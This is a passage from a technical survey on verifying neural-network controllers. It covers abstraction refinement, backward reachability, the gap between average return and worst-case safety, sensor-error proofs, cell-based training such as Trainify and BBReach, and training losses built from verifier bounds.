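Cutting every piece wastes effort if only a few of them cause the alarm. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses the alarm to decide where to add precision. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for systems with a very large but finite number of states. The verifier begins with a coarse over-approximation. When this contains a path to an unsafe state, the verifier checks whether the real system can follow that path. If it can, the path is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier refines the over-approximation at the point where the real system can no longer follow the path, then starts again.

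In the rotating system, the box at step 3 contains states with x1 above 2. Each step multiplies a state's distance from the origin by 0.9, so these states would have been at least 2.47 from the origin at step 1. Every state in the box at step 1 is within 1.8 of the origin, so none of them can lead to the violation. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and the verifier must have introduced the error when it boxed the set at step 2.

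The refinement has to separate two groups of states in that box. The states that can be reached from the box at step 1 satisfy |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1.62, and those that lead to the violation satisfy |x1| + |x2| > 3.14. Four slanted lines are enough to separate them. A verifier that can only make horizontal and vertical cuts needs many small boxes to do the same, so the success of CEGAR depends on the kinds of cut it can make.

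With ordinary cuts, choosing where to refine saves little in this system. When the verifier cuts the initial set into 16 boxes, only the 12 outer ones cause the alarm at step 8. Dividing each of those into four gives 52 boxes in total, compared with 64 if the verifier divides all 16. The boxes grow at the same rate everywhere, so the verifier has no small region to concentrate on. Selective refinement is more promising when one decision boundary or one narrow passage causes most of the surplus. Julian and Kochenderfer's car is an example, since their verifier had to keep dividing the boxes in which the car seemed to get stuck.

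In their test on the pole, König and colleagues cut one part of the initial set more finely, which removed 16 of 21 reported violations. This amounts to one round of such a refinement. They did not keep refining until they had a proof for all 200 steps, so the test shows that one round often removes a particular alarm, but not how many rounds a full proof would need.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann applied CEGAR to neural controllers in 2023, grouping states by which of a list of conditions they satisfy. Trainify also refines its groups of states after a failed verification, but it retrains the controller each time. For a finite system, the refinement must end by the time each group contains a single state. With continuous variables it may continue forever, particularly if the controller is safe by a very small margin. Checking a counterexample is also harder than in the rotating system. A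 simulated run that stays safe does not prove the counterexample spurious, because another run through the same sets might follow it.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A verifier can also work backwards, finding the states that lead to harm and checking whether the initial set contains any of them. To do this, it must find the states from which the network's action would bring the machine into a given set. Networks are easy to run forwards but have no simple inverse, so the verifier searches for these states across a large region, called the operating domain. The size of this region makes the bounds on the network and the dynamics loose.

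The choice of domain can decide the verifier's result even without a network. In the rotating system, the states with x1 > 2 are unsafe. To reach one of them, the system must have been in a state with x1 − x2 > 3.14 one step earlier. If the domain is [−3, 3]², the smallest box around these earlier states covers x1 from 0.14 to 3 and x2 from −3 to −0.14. This box overlaps the initial square, so the verifier raises a false alarm after a single backward step, sooner than it did going forwards. If the domain is [−2, 2]², the box starts at x1 = 1.14 and doesn't overlap the initial square. The smaller domain is legitimate here because the last state before the first violation is still safe.

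Akinwande and colleagues shrink the domain automatically. Their program first computes a box around all states in the domain that might reach the unsafe set. It then uses that box as the new domain, which allows tighter bounds on the network and the dynamics, and computes a new box. It repeats this until the improvement in volume falls below 1% or it has done ten rounds. They compared it with an earlier program, HyBReach-MILP, by calculating five steps backwards in three problems. For the medium-sized controllers, the volumes of the boxes and the computing times were:

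| Problem | HyBReach-MILP | New method, fixed domain | New method, shrinking domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| Simple car | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Attitude control | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

Shrinking the domain reduced the volume about 200-fold for attitude control, which has six state variables, but less than fourfold for the other two problems. The comparison with HyBReach-MILP is less clear because that program often reached its time limit and returned whatever bounds it had, so the limit accounts for part of its extra volume. On TORA, the easiest problem, HyBReach-MILP was faster and slightly tighter than the new method with a fixed domain.

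To prove that a controller reaches a goal, the verifier must instead compute a backward set that lies entirely inside the true one, because a proof based on a set with even one state that misses the goal could be wrong. The most successful of the methods that Akinwande and colleagues tried takes sample states, keeps those that reach the target and looks for the largest box among them. A forward analysis then tries to prove that every state in this box reaches the target, and if it fails, the program tries a smaller box. This took about an hour and a half for attitude control. An earlier program, BURNS, found no usable set for either of the two harder problems.

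FABRIC, the strategy that Akinwande and colleagues build from these parts, divides the horizon between the two directions. For the simple car it calculates 47 steps forwards from the initial set and three backwards from the unsafe set. The car is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them also avoids all the backward sets. For a goal, the last forward set must lie inside the backward one. With the largest controllers, the computing times were:

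| Problem | Forward only, both requirements | FABRIC, unsafe set | FABRIC, goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Simple car | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Attitude control | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

A single forward run checks both requirements, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. In checking both, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on the simple car, but it took about twice as long on attitude control and nearly eight times as long on TORA. The backward part saves time only when the last few forward steps are slow to compute and the backward sets are comparatively quick.

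These times do not measure how many false alarms FABRIC removes, because the comparison includes no case in which forward analysis fails and FABRIC finds a proof. Akinwande and colleagues also fixed the division of the horizon in advance and analysed at least three quarters of it forwards. The best division varies by problem, so a user with a new controller would have to find it by trial, and each trial on a problem like attitude control takes an hour or more.

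## What the agent samples and what the verifier must cover

Every verifier described so far starts from a finished controller. In reinforcement learning, an agent produces that controller. An agent is a program that acts, receives a numerical reward at each step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. It visits one state at a time, and its score is an average over the runs it makes. It acts on observations, such as camera images or noisy position estimates, which may differ from the true state. A proof must cover every start in the initial set, however rare, and every observation that a state could produce. A controller can therefore score almost perfectly and still fail verification, and the score does little to show whether the failure is real.

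### Average return and the worst run

The total reward of a run is its return. Training pushes up the average return over random starts, while safety depends on the worst start. These two measures can disagree even when the reward counts the steps before failure, as in the usual version of the pole on a cart, which gives one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Suppose one controller keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps from 99% of starts and drops it at step 100 from the other 1%, while another drops it at step 496 from every start. Both have an average return of 496, but if the pole has to stay up for 200 steps, only the second controller is safe.

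König and colleagues found a similar disagreement in trained decision trees. They added 32 trees made with SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly, to the 21 VIPER trees described earlier. From each group they picked three trees that averaged at least 490 points over 30 runs. Their verifier proved these six controllers safe for ten steps but not for 200, and for one of them the proof covered only 27 steps. An earlier study of VIPER trees used a horizon of ten steps, which would not have revealed a problem with any of the six.

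Two of the six trees really are unsafe. One of them, called d10, drops the pole or leaves the track within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, a failure rate p of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that N random runs include at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is close to Np when Np is small. For 1,000 runs it is about 1 in 8,000. (Twelve failures are few, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 16,000.) These failures lower the average return by at most 0.00006 points out of 500.

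If N test runs all succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. With a failure rate of p, the probability that all N runs succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Runs | Chance of including a failure as rare as d10's | Limit on the failure rate if every run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0004% | 10% |
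| 1,000 | 0.012% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 0.003% |
| 10 million | 70% | 0.00003% |

Training is also a test of this kind. The SYMPOL trees trained for 50 million steps, or about 100,000 full-length runs. A failure as rare as d10's would occur in only about one in 80 such training sessions, and then in just one of the 100,000 runs.

The failing starts may be far apart, and they may be easy to describe. If they formed one box, it would span almost 2% of the range of each of the four state variables, since 0.0186⁴ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With more variables, a box of the same relative width would hold an even smaller share of the starts. The limit of 3/N also holds only if the starts in use follow the same distribution as those in the test, whereas a proof doesn't depend on any distribution.

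### States that no run visits

The other four trees may be unsafe or may have caused false alarms. One of them, d9, is the only VIPER tree for which the search through 100 million starts found no violation. Its failure rate is therefore below 3 × 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence, but it may still fail from a region too small for the search to hit.

Some proofs are probably missing because of surplus in the verifier's sets, since dividing the starting states more finely removed most of the reported violations in the test described earlier. The verifier also ran out of memory on some trees. König and colleagues conclude that return does not rank controllers by safety. The number of proved steps does not rank them reliably either, because it is only a lower limit on how long a controller is safe. If two trees are equally safe, the one that cuts the sets into more pieces may have the shorter proof.

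Sampling therefore overlooks dangerous starts, while the verifier's sets contain dangerous states that may not be reachable.

### Errors in the observations

A controller that sees the wrong state may choose the wrong action. The machine x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) shows how much this can matter. Suppose the controller receives x + e instead of x, where the error e can take any value from −ē to ē at each step, and that it responds with −k times this reading. Then

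x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) − k e(t).

In the long run, for k between 0 and 2, the state can be as far from zero as kē/(1 − |1 − k|). With k = 0.5 this distance is ē, and with k = 1.5 it is 3ē. Without sensor errors, both controllers would halve the distance to zero at every step. The system can actually deviate further with k = 1.5, so even a perfectly tight verifier would find the wider range.

Lin and colleagues build such errors into the proof with their verifier, RoVer-CoRe. They join the sensor, the program that estimates the state and the controller into one function, whose only outside inputs are the errors and any physical disturbances. The verifier then looks for the most harmful sequence of errors. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. In a version with discrete steps and no disturbances, the calculation sets V(x, T) = l(x) at the horizon T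 and works backwards:

V(x, t) = min { l(x), minimum over e of V(x′, t + 1) },

where x′ is the next state if the estimate is wrong by e. Wherever V is positive at the start, no permitted sequence of errors leads to a failure. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time version of this on a grid of states.

The test case is an aircraft that taxies at 5 metres per second and has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A formula turns these two estimates into a turning rate. The formula is so simple that the worst error at each grid point is always one of the extremes, and the verifier can account for it without adding any surplus from the controller.

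The difficult part is deciding how large an error to allow, because no formula describes which pictures a camera might take. Lin and colleagues therefore ran the network on test pictures from a flight simulator, measured its errors, and chose bounds that contained a given share of them, which they call the coverage. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, the proof succeeded up to a coverage of 0.9968. At 0.997 the same controller was unsafe, though other settings of its two gains remained safe. So the verdict depended on a few of the largest errors in the test set.

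A coverage of 0.9968 means that 99.68% of individual errors fall within the bounds, not that the aircraft is safe with a probability of 99.68%. If the camera took ten pictures a second and their errors were independent, all 200 errors in a run would fall within the bounds only 53% of the time. That is not the probability of safety either, because errors in successive pictures are unlikely to be independent and an error outside the bounds need not cause an accident. The proof covers runs in which every error stays within the bounds, but it does not establish how often that happens, which depends on the camera and the weather.

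The failure at 0.997 could still be a false alarm about the real aircraft. The calculation allows the estimate to be wrong by any permitted amount at any moment, but a perception network probably makes similar errors on similar pictures. There may therefore be no sequence of runway pictures that produces the worst sequence of errors. This kind of false alarm comes from an overly permissive model of the observations, so a tighter reachable set would not remove it. Lin and colleagues leave more detailed models, such as networks that generate the pictures, to future work.

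Their second example is a rover that estimates its position in the dark from camera pictures. The permitted error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis and returns to zero when the rover switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. One controller plans its route by looking ahead, and the other is a network trained to imitate it. The verifier can list every action that the possible errors could cause the planner to take, but for the network it uses α,β-CROWN to enclose those actions in a box. The network had a larger set of states without a proof, partly because it imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the box is too large. Only the states added by the oversized box are false alarms. Lin and colleagues also used the verifier to calculate how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and made the headlights come on just before that time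 ran out.

Sampling did badly at finding harmful errors. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of the planner from every grid state, with random errors, and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. The results settled after a tenth of the runs, but sampling still missed many states from which the exact calculation found a collision. A stable estimate can be misleading here because random errors partly cancel, while the worst ones reinforce each other. In the one-variable machine with k = 1.5, errors drawn uniformly and independently from the permitted range give the state a standard deviation of ē. For the state to reach 3ē, the errors have to alternate between their two extremes for many steps in a row.

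### Giving the agent cells instead of points

Sensor errors make the controller's information about the state imprecise. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at East China Normal University and their colleagues tried making it imprecise deliberately, so that the agent would learn from sets of states from the beginning. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, divide the range of each state variable into short intervals, which cuts the state space into small boxes, or cells. Whenever the system is in a cell, the network receives the ends of that cell's intervals instead of the exact state. It therefore needs two inputs for each variable, but otherwise the usual training algorithms work unchanged.

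Because all the states in a cell get the same action, the verifier can find that action by running the network once. It doesn't have to enclose the network's output, however large or steep the network is. For example, in the machine x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), we can cut the range from −1 to 1 into ten cells and let the action be minus the midpoint of the cell. From the cell [0, 0.2] the action is −0.1, and the next state lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic gives exactly this range. For the original controller u = −x, interval arithmetic with ten pieces gave [−0.2, 0.2], although the true next state was always 0.

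But the blurred controller is also less accurate. It makes a state of 0.05 alternate between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. If the requirement were to come within 0.01 of zero, interval arithmetic would raise a false alarm for u = −x, while the blurred controller would violate the requirement. Finer cells reduce the error, but in four dimensions halving their width multiplies their number by 16.

Jin and colleagues turn the cells into a graph. For each cell, they compute a box around all possible next states and draw an arrow to every cell the box touches. A model checker, a standard program for checking finite systems, then tests the requirement on all paths through the graph. This can cover an unlimited horizon because the paths can loop.

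The arrows also reintroduce false alarms. For example, suppose the underpowered car in the valley has a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02. In one step, the position increases by the velocity, while the engine adds 0.001 to the velocity and gravity adds −0.0025 cos(3p), where p is the position. The next position is then between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity is between −0.0015 and 0.0189. This box touches four cells with a total area more than three times its own, and the model checker treats every state in those cells as reachable. The extra states come from rounding the box outwards to whole cells, even though the action is exact.

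Jin and colleagues report such a case for a pendulum. They required that whenever the angle is zero or negative, the angular velocity eventually becomes zero or positive. The check failed, which they attribute to extra cells in the graph. They did not prove the requirement by other means, so the failure is only a likely false alarm.

Their results for the pole on a cart show how hard it was to choose the size of the cells. The pole's angle had to stay below π/15, or about 0.209 radians. With the three coarser divisions, the model checker found a violation. With the finest, it reached a limit of one million cells before finishing. When the researchers raised the permitted angle to 0.22, the model checker completed proofs for two of the intermediate divisions, in about 13 and 8 minutes. The researchers trained a new controller for each division, so the differences reflect the controllers as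 well as the precision of the check.

In the main experiment on the pole, the check stopped after ten million cells and more than four hours. Jin and colleagues call the property partially verified, but finding no violation in the visited cells does not prove it. The initial set was also small, since each variable ranged only from 0 to 0.01. Its volume was a ten-thousandth of that used by König and colleagues. For the car in the valley, Jin and colleagues obtained complete proofs with 1.3 million cells and about 20 minutes of computing, but the starting position ranged only from −0.5001 to −0.5.

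Coarse cells harmed only some controllers. The pendulum's return was almost the same with all three cell sizes, while the pole and the car did better with finer cells. With the finest cells, the return eventually matched that of ordinary training in all four problems tested.

### Trainify

Choosing the cells by trial and error is slow, and small cells are wasteful where large ones would do. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses failed proofs to determine which cells to split. It starts with large cells, trains a controller on them and checks the resulting graph. If the check fails, it splits the cells where the violation occurs, only along the variables in the requirement, and trains again. For example, if the car has to reach a certain position, a cell that spans positions from 0 to 0.2 becomes two cells that meet at 0.1, with the velocity range unchanged. The cycle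 ends when all the requirements pass.

This is the abstraction refinement described earlier, with a training phase added to every round. Unlike the classical method, it never tests whether a counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that a violating cell doesn't identify the exact starting state that led to it, so they cut the cell in either case. Smaller cells make the check more precise if the alarm was false, and let the controller choose more varied actions if the failure was real. A false alarm can cause unnecessary rounds of training, but it doesn't directly penalise a safe action. It is unclear how much learning carries over between rounds, because Jin and colleagues write that training resumes after a cut, whereas König and colleagues describe the controller as retrained from scratch.

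Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and requirement in its tests, which covered six control problems. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary controllers and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a verifier that encloses the network's output. It proved eight of the 16. None of the other eight is a confirmed false alarm, so the comparison is not strong evidence that training on cells prevents false alarms. Verisig 2.0 could not handle the problem in six of those cases. It returned "unknown" in the other two, where simulations found 27 and 23 violations, so those controllers were unsafe.

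Ordinary training produced the two unsafe controllers, both on a problem called B2, in which the system has to reach a target region. Their average returns were −26 and −24, higher than the −29 and −27 of the controllers that Trainify proved correct on the same problem. In the other eight comparisons, Trainify's returns were equal or slightly better.

Trainify verified some controllers faster than Verisig 2.0 and others more slowly. For the car with a network that had two layers of 200 neurons, Trainify checked the goal in 29 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 needed more than an hour. On a smaller network for problem B1, Trainify took 89 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took under five seconds. Training on cells took longer in most tests, and about twice as long for TORA, the cart with a rotating arm. These training times are for one round, so a controller that needs many cuts takes correspondingly longer.

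The proofs also depend on a general-purpose numerical optimiser. Trainify uses it to find the largest and smallest value of each variable, which define the box around the next states. The optimiser usually finds these extremes when the function is smooth and the cell is small, but it isn't guaranteed to. If it missed one, the graph could lack an arrow and the proof would be unsound.

### Cells as a layer of the network

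*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, from the same year, moves the division into the network itself. An extra layer after the input replaces each variable x by the two ends of its interval. If the range starts at L and the intervals have width d, the lower end is

L + d · ⌊(x − L)/d⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number, and the upper end is d higher. With L = 0 and d = 0.1, for instance, 0.35 becomes the pair 0.3 and 0.4. Training leaves this layer fixed and adjusts the others as usual.

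The accompanying verifier, BBReach, removes one source of surplus in the earlier graphs. It cuts each box along the cell boundaries instead of rounding it outwards to whole cells, then runs the network once for each piece and moves only that piece forward. The pieces could multiply at every step, so BBReach merges boxes that overlap or nearly touch. Merging adds a little surplus, as do approximating the machine's motion and drawing a new box around each piece.

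BBReach proved all 28 of its test cases, in which the system had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. Polar proved 24 and failed to finish the other four. Verisig 2.0 proved 11, and 14 of the 17 it missed used ReLU networks, which it could not analyse. The verifiers also worked on different controllers, because BBReach needs the extra layer, while the other two were given ordinary networks of the same size. The results therefore support the combination of training and verification, but they don't measure how many false alarms either part removed.

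BBReach's advantage was clearest on large networks. In one problem with three state variables, it took 13 seconds for a network with three layers of 100 neurons and 8 seconds for one with four layers of 200, while Polar's time rose from 38 to 157 seconds. Polar was faster on some small networks, because those problems needed fine cells and BBReach had many pieces to move. In one of those problems, BBReach took 43 seconds and Polar took three.

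Even with cells, the agent learned from sampled runs and an average return. One run through a cell fixes the action for the whole cell, but runs that start close together can later enter different cells and end up far apart. Training could still miss a rare failure, and only verification afterwards would find it.

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. None of BBReach, Polar and Verisig 2.0 is among the four verifiers in the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, so the old results don't show how training on cells would compare with today's tools. Later work from the BBReach group uses controllers that are linear in each piece of the state space, so the action can vary within a piece. The controller u = −x, for example, would need only one piece.

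Decision trees keep the constant actions, but training sets the boundaries. A SYMPOL tree of depth 7 has at most 128 regions, compared with the millions of cells in the early experiments on the pole. König and colleagues list two other verifiers for such controllers: a 2023 method that follows sets of states in continuous time, and a 2024 method for groups of trees with an unlimited horizon. Their program also uses the unproved regions as starting points for further training. Other recent methods add the verifier's bounds to the training loss.

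## Training experiments that use the verifier's bounds as a loss

Cells and decision trees make a controller easier to verify by restricting its form. Training can also improve verifiability directly if the loss, the number that training reduces, includes the verifier's bound. After each change to the controller, the verifier recomputes its over-approximation, and the loss is higher if this set is larger or overlaps more of the unsafe region. Several groups have trained controllers this way and then proved them safe. But the bound includes the verifier's own error, so training reduces that error too, which sometimes makes the controller work less well.

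### What the gradient contains

Let w stand for the controller's weights and V(w) for its worst true violation, the amount by which the worst run exceeds the safety limit. V is zero or negative if the controller is safe. The verifier computes an upper bound on V, which we can write as

B(w) = V(w) + E(w),

where E is the verifier's error and is never negative. A false alarm is the case V ≤ 0 < B.

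Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. This direction is −∇B, where the gradient ∇B lists the slope of B with respect to each weight. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

∇B = ∇V + ∇E.

A step of size η changes the two parts by approximately

change in V = −η(|∇V|² + ∇V·∇E)

change in E = −η(|∇E|² + ∇V·∇E).

These add up to −η|∇B|², so a small step reduces the bound wherever its gradient isn't zero, but it may not reduce V. If ∇E points against ∇V and is larger, V rises, and the controller becomes less safe while its loss falls. If small changes in the weights don't affect V at all, the step reduces only E.

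All of this can happen in the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with x starting between −1 and 1. Suppose the controller is u = −kx, built from two ReLUs as before, and training adjusts only k. The state must be within 0.6 of zero after one step. Its true half-width is |1 − k|, so every k from 0.4 to 1.6 is safe. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 + k on this half-width. At k = 0.5 the controller is safe, with a true half-width of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. As k increases from there, the true half-width changes with a slope of −1 and the error in the bound, 2k, with a slope of +2. The bound therefore has a slope of +1, so training reduces k. The controller becomes unsafe below k = 0.4, but the bound keeps improving until k = 0, where the controller does nothing.

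With linear bounds and the best slopes, the half-width is the larger of 1 − k and k/2, so training stops at a different place:

| Bound used as the loss | Half-width for k from 0 to 1 | Lowest at | True half-width there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 1 − k | k = 1 | 0 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | Larger of 1 − k and k/2 | k = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Intervals | 1 + k | k = 0 | 1 |

The controller trained on linear bounds is provably safe with the verifier, but each step covers only two thirds of the distance to zero, while the best controller reaches zero in one step. Stopping training as soon as the proof succeeds would limit the loss of performance. For instance, when training starts from k = 1.5, the linear bound drops to 0.6 at k = 1.2, before the error has distorted the result.

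A bound of zero or less still proves safety, however the training arrived at it, because V is never larger than B.

### Which angles the training selects

In the rotating system, the error can decide which of many safe controllers training selects. Suppose that training adjusts the angle θ by which the closed loop turns the state at each step, while the shrinking by a tenth stays fixed. Every angle keeps both variables within the limit of 2, by the same argument as for 45 degrees. But a verifier that boxes the set after every step multiplies its width by

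0.9(|cos θ| + |sin θ|)

each time. The boxes stop growing only if this factor is at most 1, which requires θ to be within about 6.8 degrees of a multiple of 90. For a limited horizon of T steps, the factor raised to the power T must not exceed 2:

| Horizon | Greatest distance from a multiple of 90° | Share of all angles with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 36.8° | 82% |
| 10 steps | 12.4° | 27% |
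| 20 steps | 9.4° | 21% |
| 100 steps | 7.3° | 16% |
| Unlimited | 6.8° | 15% |

If the half-width of the last box is the loss, training moves a controller that starts at 44 degrees towards 0, and one that starts at 46 degrees towards 90. At exactly 45 degrees the slope of the loss is zero, so training wouldn't move the controller at all. The box at 45 degrees reaches a half-width of about 125 over 20 steps. Turning the angle to 0 reduces the largest computed half-width to 1, but the largest true half-width only falls from 1.27 to 1, so almost all of the improvement is a reduction in the verifier's error.

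The behaviour changes much more than the safety margin does. At 0 degrees the state heads straight for the origin, while at 90 degrees it circles in quarter turns. If the task called for eighth turns, training on these bounds would push the controller away from them. Training with a different verifier would favour different controllers. A verifier that draws a new box only after every second step can also verify controllers with angles within 7.9 degrees of 45, and one that uses zonotopes can verify controllers at every angle.

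### Steep controllers and missing gradients

In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried an early form of this training. They used ReachNN as their verifier for networks and treated it as a black box with no formula for its gradient, so they changed the controller's weights slightly in both directions, verified both versions and compared the results. One of their scores was the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe region or, if the two overlapped, the negative of the overlap's size. A similar score rewarded overlap with the goal.

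One of their test problems was cruise control. The car starts at a speed of 48 to 52, 122 to 124 units behind another car driving at 40. The gap must stay above 120 and later reach a goal range of 145 to 155. Training found a provably correct linear controller after about 60 updates. The reachable sets were easy to compute because both the car's dynamics and the controller were linear.

The method failed with a neural network and a horizon of 75 steps. The car has to brake and then accelerate, which requires a steep controller, and ReachNN's error grows with steepness. Wang and colleagues explain that the error can become so large that a small change in the weights doesn't change the computed set. The two verified versions then get the same score, so comparing them gives no direction for updating the weights.

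They worked around this with a hybrid controller. A network controls the car for the first six steps, long enough to avoid the unsafe region, and a linear controller then brings the car to the goal over the remaining 50. The verifier's limits thus determined the controller's design, and the network has only a small part in it.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained networks with DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but ReachNN could not verify them. In cruise control, its sets exploded after about ten steps. At least one of 500 simulated runs failed there, though the verdict looks like a false alarm because 99.8% of the runs were safe. In the other problem, an oscillator, about a fifth of the runs missed the goal. Neither "unknown" verdict was therefore a false alarm about the whole requirement, although the verifier's sets were too loose to show what was wrong.

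### A penalty on the volume of the bounds

CROWN calculates its bounds with ordinary arithmetic, so a program can differentiate them in the same way as the output of a network. One backward pass through the calculation gives the slope for every weight, and there is no need to run the verifier on perturbed copies. Chaudhury and colleagues use this to train controllers without any reward from the environment. The loss is a weighted sum of several terms calculated from the reachable boxes. One is the distance from each box's centre to the goal, another is the boxes' overlap with obstacles, and a third is their total volume:

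L_vol = Σ over t of Π over i of (upper bound of xᵢ(t) − lower bound of xᵢ(t)).

Two vehicle controllers mentioned earlier have almost the same sampled runs but very different bounds. The weight on this volume term was 4 for the controller with tight bounds and 0.05 for the one with loose bounds. Since the sampled runs nearly coincide, the true sets must be about the same size, so the difference in the bounds is almost entirely error. This is the clearest example among trained controllers of a gradient that reduces E and leaves V nearly unchanged. However, it is only one pair of controllers, compared in a plot without measured volumes.

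The penalty did not always prevent a false alarm. In the obstacle problem described at the beginning, the controller whose runs avoided both obstacles while its bounds overlapped one had been trained with this penalty. It was affine, meaning a linear function of the state plus a constant. When Chaudhury and colleagues instead trained a network with three hidden layers, its bounds cleared both obstacles for all 24 steps. The network had many more weights to adjust, which may have made it easier to find a controller that did the task and had tight bounds.

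A further loss term, which penalises changes in the box from one step to the next late in the run, can extend a proof beyond the horizon. Without this term, sampled runs near the goal often suggested that the vehicle would stay there, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. Adding the term put the box at step 23 inside the box at step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step-22 box once it is inside.

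Chaudhury and colleagues report that the method also trained faster, taking 45 seconds on the oscillator compared with 188 seconds for the earlier method of Wang and colleagues. The earlier method, which uses numerical gradients, also performed poorly on the vehicle.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

The standard form of DDPG trains two networks. An actor chooses the actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace each observed state by a small box of radius ε around it. They pass this box through the actor as a zonotope and obtain a set that contains every action the actor could choose if the observation were wrong by up to ε. The machine executes only the action at the centre. The training rewards good actions as usual but adds a penalty proportional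 to

(1/ε) · ln(width of the set of actions).

One version penalizes only the width of the actor's set. The other also passes that set through the critic and penalizes its width there.

Because the penalty uses a logarithm, halving the width always reduces the penalty by the same amount, however narrow the set already is. Training therefore keeps pushing the actor to become less sensitive even after a proof has become possible, and only the task reward counteracts this.

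Wendl and colleagues measured what they call verified performance, a lower bound on the return that CORA can prove for the worst permitted observation errors. CORA could verify set-trained controllers for errors up to nine times as large as it could for the other controllers. Adversarial training, which adds individual harmful errors to the observations, made controllers more resistant to the kind of error used in training but gave no better verified performance than ordinary training. Harmful samples can show how bad V is but contain no information about E, so a controller may become more robust without becoming easier to verify.

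The same paper compares verification times for two controllers on a navigation task, which is also part of ARCH-COMP:

| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423 s | 130 s | No proof | No proof |
| Set-based | 2 s | 21 s | 4 s | 1,903 s |

The standard controller accounts for one of the confirmed false alarms in the ARCH-COMP results. All four tools verify the set-trained controller, and CORA's running time fell by a factor of more than 200.

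This result also suggests that the benefit of set-based training does not come only from exploiting the peculiarities of one verifier. The training used zonotopes, but results also improved with CROWN-Reach, which uses linear bounds, and NNV, which uses star sets. An actor that reacts less strongly to small changes gives smaller sets in any of these representations. In the rotating system, by contrast, the angles near 0 and 90 degrees have an advantage only if the verifier uses boxes.

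We can't say how much of the improvement came from the error alone. The set-trained controller behaves differently, and Wendl and colleagues show that a standard controller can hit the obstacle under small observation errors, so some of the gain is probably real robustness. The comparison also involves only one controller of each kind, so the factor of 200 may not be typical.

### Bounds through a learned model

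These methods need a mathematical model of the machine. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies the idea to four simulated robots without giving the agent their equations. CAROL, the paper's program, learns a model from experience and bounds the controller's worst-case return under that model, with an allowance for the model's error. The proofs hold only with a certain probability, since the error could exceed the allowance.

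CAROL treats the bound as a constraint. The difference between the return without disturbances and the provable worst case must be less than a threshold Δ. A multiplier increases the weight on the bound while the difference is too large and reduces it afterwards. Unlike the logarithmic penalty, this lets training concentrate on the task once the difference is below Δ.

The controllers were still hard to verify. Yang and colleagues trained with observation errors of up to 0.05 or 0.075 but ran the proofs with errors of 1/255, which are 13 to 19 times smaller. Even then, they got no good guarantee for the four-legged Ant over ten steps or for the two-legged HalfCheetah over 20. They attribute this to the accumulated effect of the disturbances and the looseness of the verifier's bounds.

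Longer horizons were also the main difficulty for Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Their program combines CROWN for the networks with Taylor models for the machine's motion, and it runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. It keeps the linear relations between variables when it passes a set from one part to the other. The training loss contains

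log(1 + the sum of the widths of all variables at all steps).

The training begins with short horizons and extends them gradually, to keep the sets from growing so large early on that they dominate the gradient.

Shen and Chou tested models and controllers for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They used 1,000 random initial sets and compared the volume of each computed set with the volume of a box around 64 simulated runs, which estimates V and E separately. The computed sets of the specially trained networks were much smaller and stayed much closer in volume to the boxes.

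Not every controller kept this advantage beyond the horizon used in training. For the quadrotor, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the sampled one at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. If the volume covers all 12 state variables, the larger ratio means that each variable's range is on average about 28% too wide. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%. Training had made the controller easier to verify, but proofs over long horizons still needed a tighter verifier.

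### Why looser bounds sometimes train better

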